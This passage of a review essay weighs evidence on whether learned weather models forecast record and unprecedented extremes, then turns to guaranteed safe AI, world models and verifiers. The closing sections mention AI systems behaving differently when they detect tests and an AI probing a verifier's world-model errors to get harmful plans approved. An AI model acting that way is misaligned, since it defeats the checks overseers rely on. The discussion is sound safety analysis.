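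Strong cyclones in ERA5 obey this balance. In the forecasts, it broke down within about 200 km of the centre, where the winds implied by the pressure field peaked too far out. This happened both in the fully trained networks and in those trained without strong storms, and any difference between the two was within the uncertainty.

A network can therefore forecast strong storms fairly well while violating the balance, so a violation is a poor warning that a model will miss them. The experiment cannot show whether good balance indicates that a network can extrapolate, because the fully trained networks had seen comparable storms and none of the others extrapolated well. There is reason to doubt that it does, because the equation specifies how wind and pressure fit together, and a weak storm can satisfy it as well as a strong one. A network forced to obey the balance might still give false reassurance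 by forecasting a storm that is too weak, but with more consistent wind and pressure.

### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

Forecasts of a flood in Dubai suggest that newer models can also apply what they learn in one region to another. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined forecasts of the storm in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. ERA5 has 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide around the city. The maximum for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Yet GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast still predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing right but predicted only about 25 mm at five days. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well, so the case does not show an advantage for learned models.

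The storm was unusual for Dubai, but many mid-latitude storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had brought as much rain or more, and these were in the training data. To find out whether GraphCast relied on them, Sun and colleagues capped those storms' rainfall at 30 mm in 12 hours, left the data around Dubai unchanged, and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm. It still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

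This experiment is good evidence that GraphCast's rainfall forecasts for Dubai depend on what it learned in other places, but weaker evidence that GraphCast could not have extrapolated. The FourCastNet experiment removed strong storms from the training data, whereas this one kept them but gave them false rainfall values. The network may have learned from the altered data that even a very wet storm brings no more than 30 mm, which a network that had never seen such storms would not have learned.

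Sun and colleagues also looked at five of the heaviest rainfalls from mid-latitude storms between 2020 and 2023, each with roughly 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included totals of up to 126 mm, but its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm. Blurring probably explains part of this shortfall. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead, although the event was equally rare in both cases. Blurring weakens every extreme, so it could also hide some ability to extrapolate, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

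This appears to be the study behind *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, an October 2026 announcement from the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list the paper as in press at *Science Advances* under a new title, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. The word "regional" is important because translocation can help forecast a city's next disaster if the training data include a similar one elsewhere, but it can't help with a storm stronger than any on Earth since 1979.

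### How far one older model supports a general claim

Sun and colleagues have varied in how widely they expect the FourCastNet result to apply. In the preprint of *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024), they expected it to hold for other models and other extreme events. In the published paper, they still extended it to other models but called for separate tests of other extremes. In a later SIAM News article, they again expected the main results to apply, more or less, to both.

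They argue that the same applies to other models because nearly all of them learn by fitting a rule that turns one atmospheric state into the next. Some evidence from other designs is consistent with this. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather forecast typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turned abruptly, such as Khanun in 2023. That test concerned unusual tracks, not unusual strength, and nothing had been removed from the training data.

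FourCastNet's design, however, may be unusually bad at forecasting storms stronger than those in its training data. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) tested learned models on a 2017 Californian storm placed in a warmer climate. FourCastNet's type of network and its successor for a spherical Earth lost almost all the effect of the warming within 24 hours. In a milder version of the test, the learned models generally responded more weakly than the physics-based model.

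The larger gap is that FourCastNet makes deterministic forecasts, while many of the best current models are probabilistic. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three probabilistic models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 past tropical cyclones. In about 90% of the 41 cases they could score for 2025 storms, FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. GenCast did so in 78%. For storms from 2021 to 2023, the figures were 68% for GenCast and 58% for FourCastNet 3, using versions trained only on ERA5.

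FGN and GenCast still made the strongest winds too weak in 2025, while the physics-based ensemble was within 10% of ECMWF's analyses on average. The learned ensembles' spread was also miscalibrated. Both models had received further training on ECMWF's operational analyses, in which cyclones are stronger than in ERA5, but their storms still resembled ERA5's. The weakness may therefore come from the original training data, although the comparison cannot prove it. Underestimating intensity does not seem inevitable for learned models, since Google DeepMind's dedicated hurricane model, whose training data also included cyclone records, ranked first for intensity in 2025.

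Despite the weak winds, both models kept wind and pressure in nearly the right relationship. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the storms' winds and pressures was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the analyses. This fits the gradient-wind result, because a model can relate the two variables well and still produce storms of the wrong strength.

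These are good results for rare storms, but they do not test extrapolation, because the models' training data included Category 5 cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues also chose only cases in which a cyclone had formed, so they did not count false alarms. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies of extreme weather in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and found that independent tests of probabilistic learned models on unprecedented events are largely lacking. Wessel and colleagues, who found such models better than ECMWF's at forecasting extreme heat, call for experiments that retrain the models on data without extremes.

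The FourCastNet result is strong evidence about FourCastNet because it held for five separately trained networks and 20 storms. Until developers of other learned models show otherwise, it justifies presuming that those models cannot forecast globally unprecedented cyclones. Sun and colleagues likewise put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that a model can extrapolate. Results from a retrained FGN or GenCast could still overturn this presumption.

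### Manufacturing a gray swan

Researchers can also use these models to search for storms that have never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) did this with the hybrid model NeuralGCM. They adjusted the starting weather to produce the storm they wanted, rather than adjusting the model's weights as in training.

Their model was Hurricane Sandy, which turned west in 2012 and struck the US East Coast with a pressure of about 940 hPa. They began with Hurricane Fiona, which in 2022 moved north over the Atlantic to Canada without striking the US East Coast. The program minimised

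J = (forecast height − target height)² + a × (change to the starting weather)² + b × (change in the first hour)²

The first term of J shrinks as the pressure falls near where Sandy came ashore, because lower pressure means a lower pressure surface. The second keeps the starting weather close to what ERA5 recorded, and the third suppresses artificial noise. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program ran a two-day forecast, calculated which small changes to the starting weather would reduce J, and made them.

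Fiona then turned west and deepened to 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast. Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, especially to a trough of low pressure in the jet stream, which merged with Fiona. Four other hurricanes also became Sandy-like storms, with pressures between 922 and 936 hPa. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes to Fiona's starting temperatures produced a comparable storm.

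Such a search finds whatever produces low pressure in the model, which could be a model error. Hakim and Agrawal needed the third term because noise built up without it. NeuralGCM's grid was also much too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane. In the unaltered forecast, Fiona's pressure was mostly 985 to 990 hPa, compared with 930 to 935 hPa in the real storm.

To check whether the 919 hPa storm is possible, Hakim and Agrawal ran the altered starting state through two finer-resolution versions of NeuralGCM, which gave 927 and 929 hPa in nearly the same place. The learned parts of these versions were trained separately, so their agreement is some evidence that the storm is possible, but they share a basic design and could share its errors. A high-resolution physics-based model would provide a more independent test, which Hakim and Agrawal leave to future work.

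Even that model could establish only that the storm would follow from the starting weather. Someone would still have to show that the starting weather could occur. Hakim and Agrawal began to test this by comparing the trough with balloon measurements. About 5.5 km up, the trough's temperature fell to −22 °C during the forecast, while the record low for that date and hour at Wallops Island, Virginia, since 1963 is −21 °C. The trough is therefore near the limit of observations, and nobody knows how likely it is to meet a hurricane.

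A record of successful forecasts cannot show whether a learned model can forecast a storm of unprecedented strength, because there are no past cases of such a storm to score. Certification would have to come from physical theory, models built on it, and observations of the storm's ingredients. Here, the view that credibility comes from known laws has a clear advantage over reliabilism.

### Adding simulated extremes to the training data

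If learned models fail because strong storms are missing from their training data, developers could add such storms. Giving more weight to the extremes already in the data can't help with events that are absent, and it may not improve forecasts of the extremes that are present. *TailWeather* (2026) presents a dataset of extreme weather and tests a small network trained to correct finished FourCastNet forecasts, with extra weight on extremes. The correction reduced wind errors at day seven by 30 to 55% but made the forecasts worse at detecting extremes at every lead time. Because it changed only the final output, putting extra weight on extremes during the main training might work better.

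Generative networks could produce stronger storms, but Sun and colleagues note that nobody had shown these would be physically realistic beyond the networks' own training data. They prefer storms from physics-based or theoretical models, although developers would still have to fit each storm into a realistic global atmosphere. Ordinary simulations also produce very few extremes. According to UChicago News' *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?*, the team is working on using a learned model to guide a physics-based one towards these extremes.

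Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used a learned model to help sample heatwaves in PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. They ran 400 simulations side by side. At set times, the learned model forecast how each would develop, and the program copied the runs most likely to end in a heatwave and stopped those least likely to. To keep the final probabilities right, the program also corrected for the copying, roughly as if each of two copies counted as half a run.

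The method gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years. The learned model alone gave wrong frequencies even for heatwaves expected every few decades, but it was still useful as a guide because it only had to rank the runs. PlaSim calculated every heatwave, which makes the results easier to trust than a storm simulated by a learned model alone. However, Lancelin and colleagues did not test how well PlaSim's extremes match those in the real world.

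Messori and colleagues describe training on simulations of warmer climates as largely untested for forecasting unprecedented weather. The two-climate experiments with learned convection schemes give some reason for optimism, since those schemes worked once their training data covered the warmer climate. But this approach extends the training data so that the model doesn't have to extrapolate, rather than teaching it to do so. Forecasts of the strongest storms would then depend on how well the physics-based model had simulated them.

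## Whether learned models forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Storms of unprecedented strength are very rare, but on most days some places are hotter, colder or windier than they have been at that time of year for decades. These local records give researchers hundreds of thousands of cases to score. Two studies from 2026 used such cases and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that ECMWF's physics-based model forecast records better than leading learned models. Wessel and colleagues found that two learned ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Both results can be right, because Zhang and colleagues tested deterministic models and Wessel and colleagues tested ensembles. Zhang and colleagues attribute the learned deterministic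 models' poor performance to a failure to extrapolate beyond the training data, while Wessel and colleagues think that much of the apparent failure comes from comparing two different kinds of forecast.

### Records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues took the most extreme value in ERA5 for each grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the years that supplied most of the models' training data. They counted anything beyond that value in a test year as a record, so an unusually mild January day can be a heat record. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, because one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.

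One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, made with the IFS on a 9 km grid. Over all days in 2020, the three learned models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times, and GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. On record days, HRES beat all three for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, by the widest margin at short ones. The pattern was the same in 2018.

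The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated the intensity of those that occurred. In forecasts two days ahead, their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record. The errors of HRES, a physics-based model, grew much less, and hardly at all for cold records. Zhang and colleagues think that the learned models behave as if a soft cap held their forecasts near the most extreme local value in the training data, whereas physical equations contain no such cap.

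### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the days when a record fell is known to reward exaggeration. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if people judge forecasters only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. In their simulation, a perfect forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67, while an "extremist" forecast that always added 2.5 to it had an error of 6.96. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

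The same thing happens with temperatures. Suppose a town's record is 41 °C and, given everything known today, its temperature three days from now is normally distributed with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The record is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of breaking it is 6.7%. When the record is broken, the temperature averages 41.9 °C. The table compares three ways of forecasting many such days, with typical errors given as root-mean-square errors.

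| Forecast | How often it predicts a record | Average shortfall on record days | Typical error on record days | Typical error on all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 38 °C, the true mean | Never | 3.9 °C | 4.0 °C | 2.0 °C |
| A random draw from the true distribution | 6.7% of days | 3.9 °C | 4.4 °C | 2.8 °C |
| Always 41.9 °C | Every day | None | 0.8 °C | 4.4 °C |

A model trained on squared error should forecast the mean, 38 °C. It therefore never predicts a record, and its forecast is much too low whenever one occurs, even though its typical error over all days is the smallest of the three. Someone who looked only at record days would prefer the forecaster who predicts 41.9 °C every day.

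### Scoring probabilities instead

Forecasters can avoid the dilemma by stating probabilities and scoring them on every day, including the days when nothing unusual happens. The Brier score does this for a single event:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the true chance is c, the expected score works out as

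c(1 − c) + (p − c)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when p equals c. In the example, stating the true probability of 6.7% gives an expected score of 0.062, ruling out a record gives 0.067, and forecasting one with certainty gives 0.93. Statisticians call a score proper if, as here, no other forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities.

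The CRPS, which some developers use to train learned ensembles, extends the Brier score to a whole distribution. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where y is the observed temperature and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. In the example, the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 1.1 °C, and a flat statement that it will be 38 °C has one of 1.6 °C. To concentrate on extremes, researchers can add up only the thresholds above the record. This threshold-weighted CRPS is still proper. When Lerch and colleagues applied it to probabilistic versions of their forecasts, the perfect forecast came out ahead again.

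Researchers also check tail calibration, because a forecast can score well and still give unreliable probabilities for extremes. Forecasts are tail calibrated if records occur as often as they imply and exceed the old values by margins that match the forecast distribution. A model may pass ordinary calibration tests and fail this one, because ordinary days vastly outnumber extreme ones.

### Record heat in 2022

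Wessel and colleagues used these measures to compare the ECMWF ensemble with WeatherNext 2 (the public name of FGN) and an operational version of GenCast. They scored forecasts of temperature near the ground over land, from 12 hours to five days ahead. They also tested the ECMWF ensemble after applying a standard statistical correction, fitted to its past errors at each place, because weather services rarely publish raw model output.

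| Forecasts of heat records | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF ensemble, corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records observed for each one expected from the forecasts, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Records hotter than every ensemble member, across lead times | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

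The uncorrected ECMWF ensemble underestimated the probability of record heat, and the corrected one overestimated it. Both learned ensembles predicted record heat at close to the right frequency. In London on 19 July 2022, when the temperature passed the old record, every member of the ECMWF ensemble forecast too low a temperature even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures close to the one observed.

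The last row of the table has the most striking figures, but they need careful reading because they cover only days when a record fell. In the example with a mean of 38 °C, even a perfect ensemble of 50 members would have every member below the observed temperature on 28% of record days. With 64 members, as in WeatherNext 2, the figure would be 23%. Ensemble size therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the models. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the learned ones, partly because it predicted too many. The learned ensembles still had better Brier scores, which account for this overprediction.

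Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same ERA5 data. For heat, these results count against that expectation. Wessel and colleagues say learned models may still have trouble extrapolating, but not enough to currently make the models' probabilistic forecasts of record heat worse than ECMWF's.

### How much smoothing explains

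Wessel and colleagues argue that the deterministic comparison was unfair. GraphCast and similar models estimate the mean of possible outcomes, which smooths away extremes, whereas HRES is a single physical simulation that may overshoot an extreme, match it or miss it. In their view, HRES's smaller errors on records reflect this difference rather than better forecasting.

In the example, about 67 of 1,000 days have a record. If HRES is treated as a random draw from the true distribution and a learned model as the true mean, HRES predicts about 67 records and the learned model predicts none. Smoothing therefore explains why the learned models forecast too few records.

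But smoothing doesn't explain why HRES forecast temperatures on record days more accurately than the learned models. A forecast drawn independently of the outcome averages 38 °C whether or not a record is set, so on record days it is 3.9 °C too low on average, the same as a forecast of the mean. Its typical error on those days is larger, at 4.4 °C against 4.0 °C, because the draw adds its own scatter. If HRES had differed from the learned models only in not smoothing, its errors on record days should have been larger than theirs.

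The growth in error that Zhang and colleagues found in the learned models also need not mean that those models failed to extrapolate. In the example, nothing caps the forecast, yet the true mean falls short on average by 3.9 °C on all record days, by 4.7 °C when the temperature beats the record by at least 1 °C, and by 5.6 °C when it does so by at least 2 °C. This increase is nearly linear. However, an independent draw would show the same increase, and HRES mostly did not.

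In Wessel and colleagues' own data, HRES does not appear to be an independent draw. On record days, its forecasts were hotter than the ECMWF ensemble average in more than 80% of cases, whereas an independent draw from a symmetric distribution would be hotter about half the time. HRES's advantage was also widest at short lead times, even though smoothing is slight a day or two ahead and Lerch and colleagues found that the forecaster's dilemma fades when outcomes are highly predictable.

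To avoid the dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that selected cases by their forecasts instead of their outcomes. They kept only cases in which HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both predicted a record, and HRES again had smaller errors. This is stronger evidence than their main result, because a perfect mean forecast should have the smaller errors in such a test. If the true distribution is centred on 42 °C, the mean has a typical error of 2.0 °C, while a random draw that happens to exceed 41 °C has one of 2.6 °C. But the check covered far fewer cases and only one learned model, and Zhang and colleagues scored both models against HRES's own analyses.

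### The same records under different scores

HRES may have more information about coming records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility for 2022. One of its co-authors was also lead author on the study that favoured HRES. All the models started from the same ECMWF analyses and were scored against them. The table combines lead times from one to ten days.

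| Records forecast for each one observed (share of observed records missed) | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.52 (47%) | 0.95 (49%) | 0.99 (62%) |
| GraphCast | 0.60 (70%) | 0.48 (70%) | 0.27 (91%) |
| Aurora | 0.38 (73%) | 0.45 (65%) | 0.15 (90%) |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.37 (82%) | 0.10 (94%) | 0.18 (96%) |

HRES missed the fewest records of every kind, but 65% of the heat records it predicted did not happen, compared with 29% for Aurora. HRES generally did best when Biegert and colleagues scored only observed records, but it came last at longer lead times when they used a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms. That score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the record on opposite sides. A city that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a heatwave might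 want misses penalised more heavily.

To measure information separately from miscalibration, Biegert and colleagues translated each forecast into the range of temperatures that had followed similar forecasts. If days on which GraphCast predicts 39 °C often turn out to be 41 °C, the translated forecast includes a good chance of 41 °C. After this step, HRES was no longer consistently ahead. It was still best at short lead times, but Aurora and GraphCast were better for cold records at medium and long ones. Biegert and colleagues conclude that all the models contained roughly similar information and that most of the differences between them came from miscalibration.

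*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a clearer advantage for the learned models. It applied the translation to forecasts for 2020, and GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, kind of monthly record and lead time considered, including records for rain and air pressure. However, the study used a grid of about 170 km, which removes much of the detail that HRES can resolve and may have eliminated HRES's advantage at short range.

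The translation also makes the forecasts look better than they would in practice, because the researchers fitted it to the same year that they scored. When they fitted it to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, the forecasts performed worse, generally by more for more extreme thresholds. GraphCast therefore seems to contain useful warnings of records that its raw forecasts understate, but a forecaster needs enough past cases to fit the translation.

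### Resolution, warmth and the choice of truth

A warm offset might also bring HRES closer to record temperatures. In the example, a random draw that was about 0.5 °C too warm would predict 1.52 records for each one observed. The offset would reduce its average shortfall on record days only from 3.9 to 3.4 °C, and its typical error would still be no smaller than that of the true mean. HRES also did better on cold and wind records, which it did not predict too often, so an offset may contribute to its advantage on heat records but can't explain its advantage in general.

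Resolution probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues took their record thresholds from ERA5, which has a grid of about 31 km. In ERA5, 2020 had 53,345 wind records over land. The HRES analyses, which have a 9 km grid, had 338,235 values above the same thresholds, more than six times as many. Many of these values probably exceed the thresholds only because a finer grid gives stronger winds. A model that had learned ERA5's smoother winds would miss these stronger winds even if it could extrapolate perfectly. Zhang and colleagues' operational comparison used the HRES analyses as the truth, so for wind it mixes the effects of resolution and extrapolation.

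In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own analyses. They chose the cases by looking for records in ERA5. Where the two datasets disagree, choosing days on which ERA5 is extreme tends to select days on which it is more extreme than HRES's analyses, so HRES had a slightly easier target. Zhang and colleagues noticed that HRES's analyses were a little less extreme on those days and suggested that the selection might be responsible.

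Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in HRES's analyses, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Their main results use HRES's analyses as the truth, and each learned model did best when scored against the kind of data it had learned to reproduce. When scored against ERA5 instead, the learned ensembles lost most of their advantage. The ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, when it is night over most land, and the learned ensembles were slightly better at 84 hours. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly scored best against ERA5 in 2020 but worst against HRES's analyses.

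Thermometer readings provide a more neutral test, although both datasets also draw on them. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the ECMWF ensemble. The station results support Wessel and colleagues' conclusion, although the margins are smaller than in their main analysis. Zhang and colleagues left a similar check of the deterministic models to future research.

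Smoothing, resolution and the choice of ground-truth data could together account for much of HRES's advantage, and HRES may also have had better information for short-range forecasts. It is unclear how much of the advantage, if any, comes from the learned models failing to extrapolate.

### Local records and global novelty

Zhang and colleagues treat any value beyond the local record as outside the training data. This definition is too broad for a model trained on the whole globe. A temperature of 41 °C may be unprecedented in a town in northern France, but the training data contain many such afternoons in Iraq. Records are also set separately for each month, so a record April temperature may be ordinary for the same town in July.

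The Dubai rainfall forecasts and the experiments that left one ocean's strong cyclones out of the training data suggest that learned models can apply what they learn in one region to another. Good forecasts of local heat records are therefore weak evidence that a model could forecast heat more extreme than any in its training data, from any region.

Some of the records were not new to the models even locally. The operational version of GraphCast was trained further on HRES's analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year 2020. It still did worse than HRES on that year's records, so their absence from the training data can't explain why it did worse. The version in the main comparison was also trained on data from 2018 and 2019, after the period that defined the records.

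A hot afternoon in France differs from one in Iraq in its soil, vegetation and surrounding weather, so their combination with the temperature may be new even if the temperature is not. Zhang and colleagues considered a definition under which a state is new if it is not a weighted average of past states. With millions of variables, nearly every state is new in that sense, so the definition can't separate records from ordinary days. Retraining the learned ensembles without the hottest events would be a better test.

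### Cold, wind, rain and other years

The favourable results for learned ensembles cover one variable in one year. Messori and colleagues note that only a few of the studies in their review deal explicitly with records. GenCast's developers reported that it had better Brier scores than the ECMWF ensemble for extreme cold and high winds, but those events were within the range of past weather. Good results for heat may not hold for wind, because temperature varies smoothly from place to place, while the strongest gusts often cover small areas.

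Individual events suggest that learned models can correctly predict the timing of a record-breaking event but misjudge its strength. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues report that, three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's arrival better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models did not reproduce the extremely sharp change in temperature. One suggested explanation is that they had learned how fast such fronts usually move, which would help them predict the timing but not the unusual temperature change.

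Rainfall forecasts are harder to test. Zhang and colleagues left rainfall out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional errors. Those errors also weaken GraphCast's good result for rainfall records in the 2020 comparison, which used ERA5 as the truth. In July 2021, a storm in the Chinese province of Henan broke the national record for rain in one hour. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast predicted the storm's location better than HRES did, and also its timing when the forecast started a few days ahead. GraphCast predicted too little total rain, even when the forecast started as the event began, and HRES predicted the total better.

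More years of data would make this comparison more reliable, since a few large heatwaves can dominate a region's results. In Australia and the southern middle latitudes, GenCast's advantage over the ECMWF ensemble for heat records in 2022 was only 1 to 2%. ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid, so the current version may miss fewer records. In a May 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues said they were doing their own evaluation of probabilistic learned models.

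## What AI safety proposals require of a world model

Some researchers want to use simulators to decide what AI systems may do. Before an AI agent acted, a program would use a world model to predict the consequences of the agent's actions and block any that were too dangerous. A flaw in the world model could let a disastrous action through, which is worse than the bad forecasts caused by a flaw in a weather model.

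### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such schemes. They doubt that testing alone can show a powerful AI system to be safe, because testers can miss serious failures and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. Their alternative has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
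- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

Suppose an AI system manages a power grid, and the specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that a hospital loses power. The AI proposes a switching plan, and the world model gives the plan's possible effects on the grid. The plan goes ahead only if the verifier can establish that the risk stays below the limit. People have to trust the world model for this to work, but they don't have to understand how the AI came up with the plan.

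The proof holds in the real world only as far as the world model does. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps should meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 steps, this is only 37%, no matter how rigorous the proof is. Raising it to 99% would require an ε of about 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, showing an ε that low by testing alone would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure.

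Dalrymple and colleagues hope that theory can provide what testing can't. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and credit better engineering theory with reducing the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Their argument is close to the view that a simulator's credibility comes from known laws.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models in levels, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Several levels involve causal models, which specify what affects what, so people can calculate the effect of changing one thing.

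| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI's training data and design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models made by humans |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited, possibly made with the help of machine learning |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
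| 5 | None. The safety specification has to hold in every possible world |

A purely learned model like AIFS belongs at Level 1. The physics-based IFS is harder to place. Experts can audit its equations, but nobody has proved that its formulas for clouds follow from fundamental physics, so it is probably closest to Level 3. One system can also combine levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker model of the people around it.

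Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. At Level 2, they propose checking whether the generator gives enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. For example, if toxicologists have a well-supported model of how a drug damages the liver, the generator should rate that model as plausible. This check could reveal that the generator had missed known science, but not that it had missed an undiscovered mechanism. It also can't be applied directly to AIFS, which outputs atmospheric states rather than causal models.

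Large language models could instead write the world model as a program that people can read and audit. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) argues that people can then check directly whether the model is coherent, rather than inferring it from a network's behaviour. A coherent program can still describe the wrong situation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) found that 134 of 135 generated models of simple games passed mechanical checks, but only 28 exactly matched the reference versions.

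### Harder questions than a forecast

A safety world model has to answer interventional questions about what would happen if an AI took a given action, even one that nobody has ever tried. A weather model, by contrast, predicts what will happen, and forecasters find out within days whether it was right.

Past records may contain little evidence about those actions, because people mostly do what they believe to be safe. Suppose grid operators have disconnected a power line 200 times without trouble, always at night when demand was low. A model that predicts no trouble at any hour fits all 200 cases, but those cases don't test its prediction for noon, when an AI might try to disconnect the line.

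A world model used for AI safety must put a reliable limit on the probability of rare disasters, so being right most of the time is not enough. An AI's actions can also change the environment in which people tested it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car's good record might no longer predict its safety if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. They think developers should assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

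### Why searching over actions makes errors worse

An agent picks whichever action its model rates most highly, so its choice depends on where the model is wrong. Errors in a weather forecasting model, by contrast, do not affect tomorrow's weather.

Suppose an agent considers 100 actions that are all equally good. The model's estimate of each action's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If developers tested the model on randomly chosen actions, they would find no bias. But because the true values are equal, the action with the highest estimate is simply the one with the largest error. For n actions, the expected size of that error is

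∫ z · n φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where Φ(z) is the probability that a single error is below z, and φ(z) is the corresponding density. For 100 actions this comes to about 2.5, so the chosen action is overrated by 2.5 standard deviations on average. For 10 actions the figure is 1.5, and for 1,000 it is 3.2.

Errors are usually larger for unfamiliar actions, which makes the problem worse. Suppose 90 of the actions are familiar and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the other 10 are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The agent will choose an unfamiliar action about 95% of the time, even though those actions are no better than the familiar ones.

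Searching can still be worthwhile. If the true values of the 100 actions also varied, and both they and the errors had a standard deviation of 1, the chosen action would be about 1.8 better than average and overrated by about the same amount. That is a good result when mistakes do little harm, but if the estimates concern safety, the agent will tend to choose actions that are more dangerous than estimated.

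*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show a world model to be safe, partly because optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes estimating the model's error separately for each region and having the verifier treat the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data.

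A verifier that uses the same flawed model can't catch these errors, because it will also calculate that the shortcut is safe. An AI that was trying to get a harmful plan approved could search for such errors. If the world model made one harmful plan in 1,000 look safe, and its errors were independent, an AI that submitted 1,000 harmful plans would have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

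### Models that err towards predicting harm

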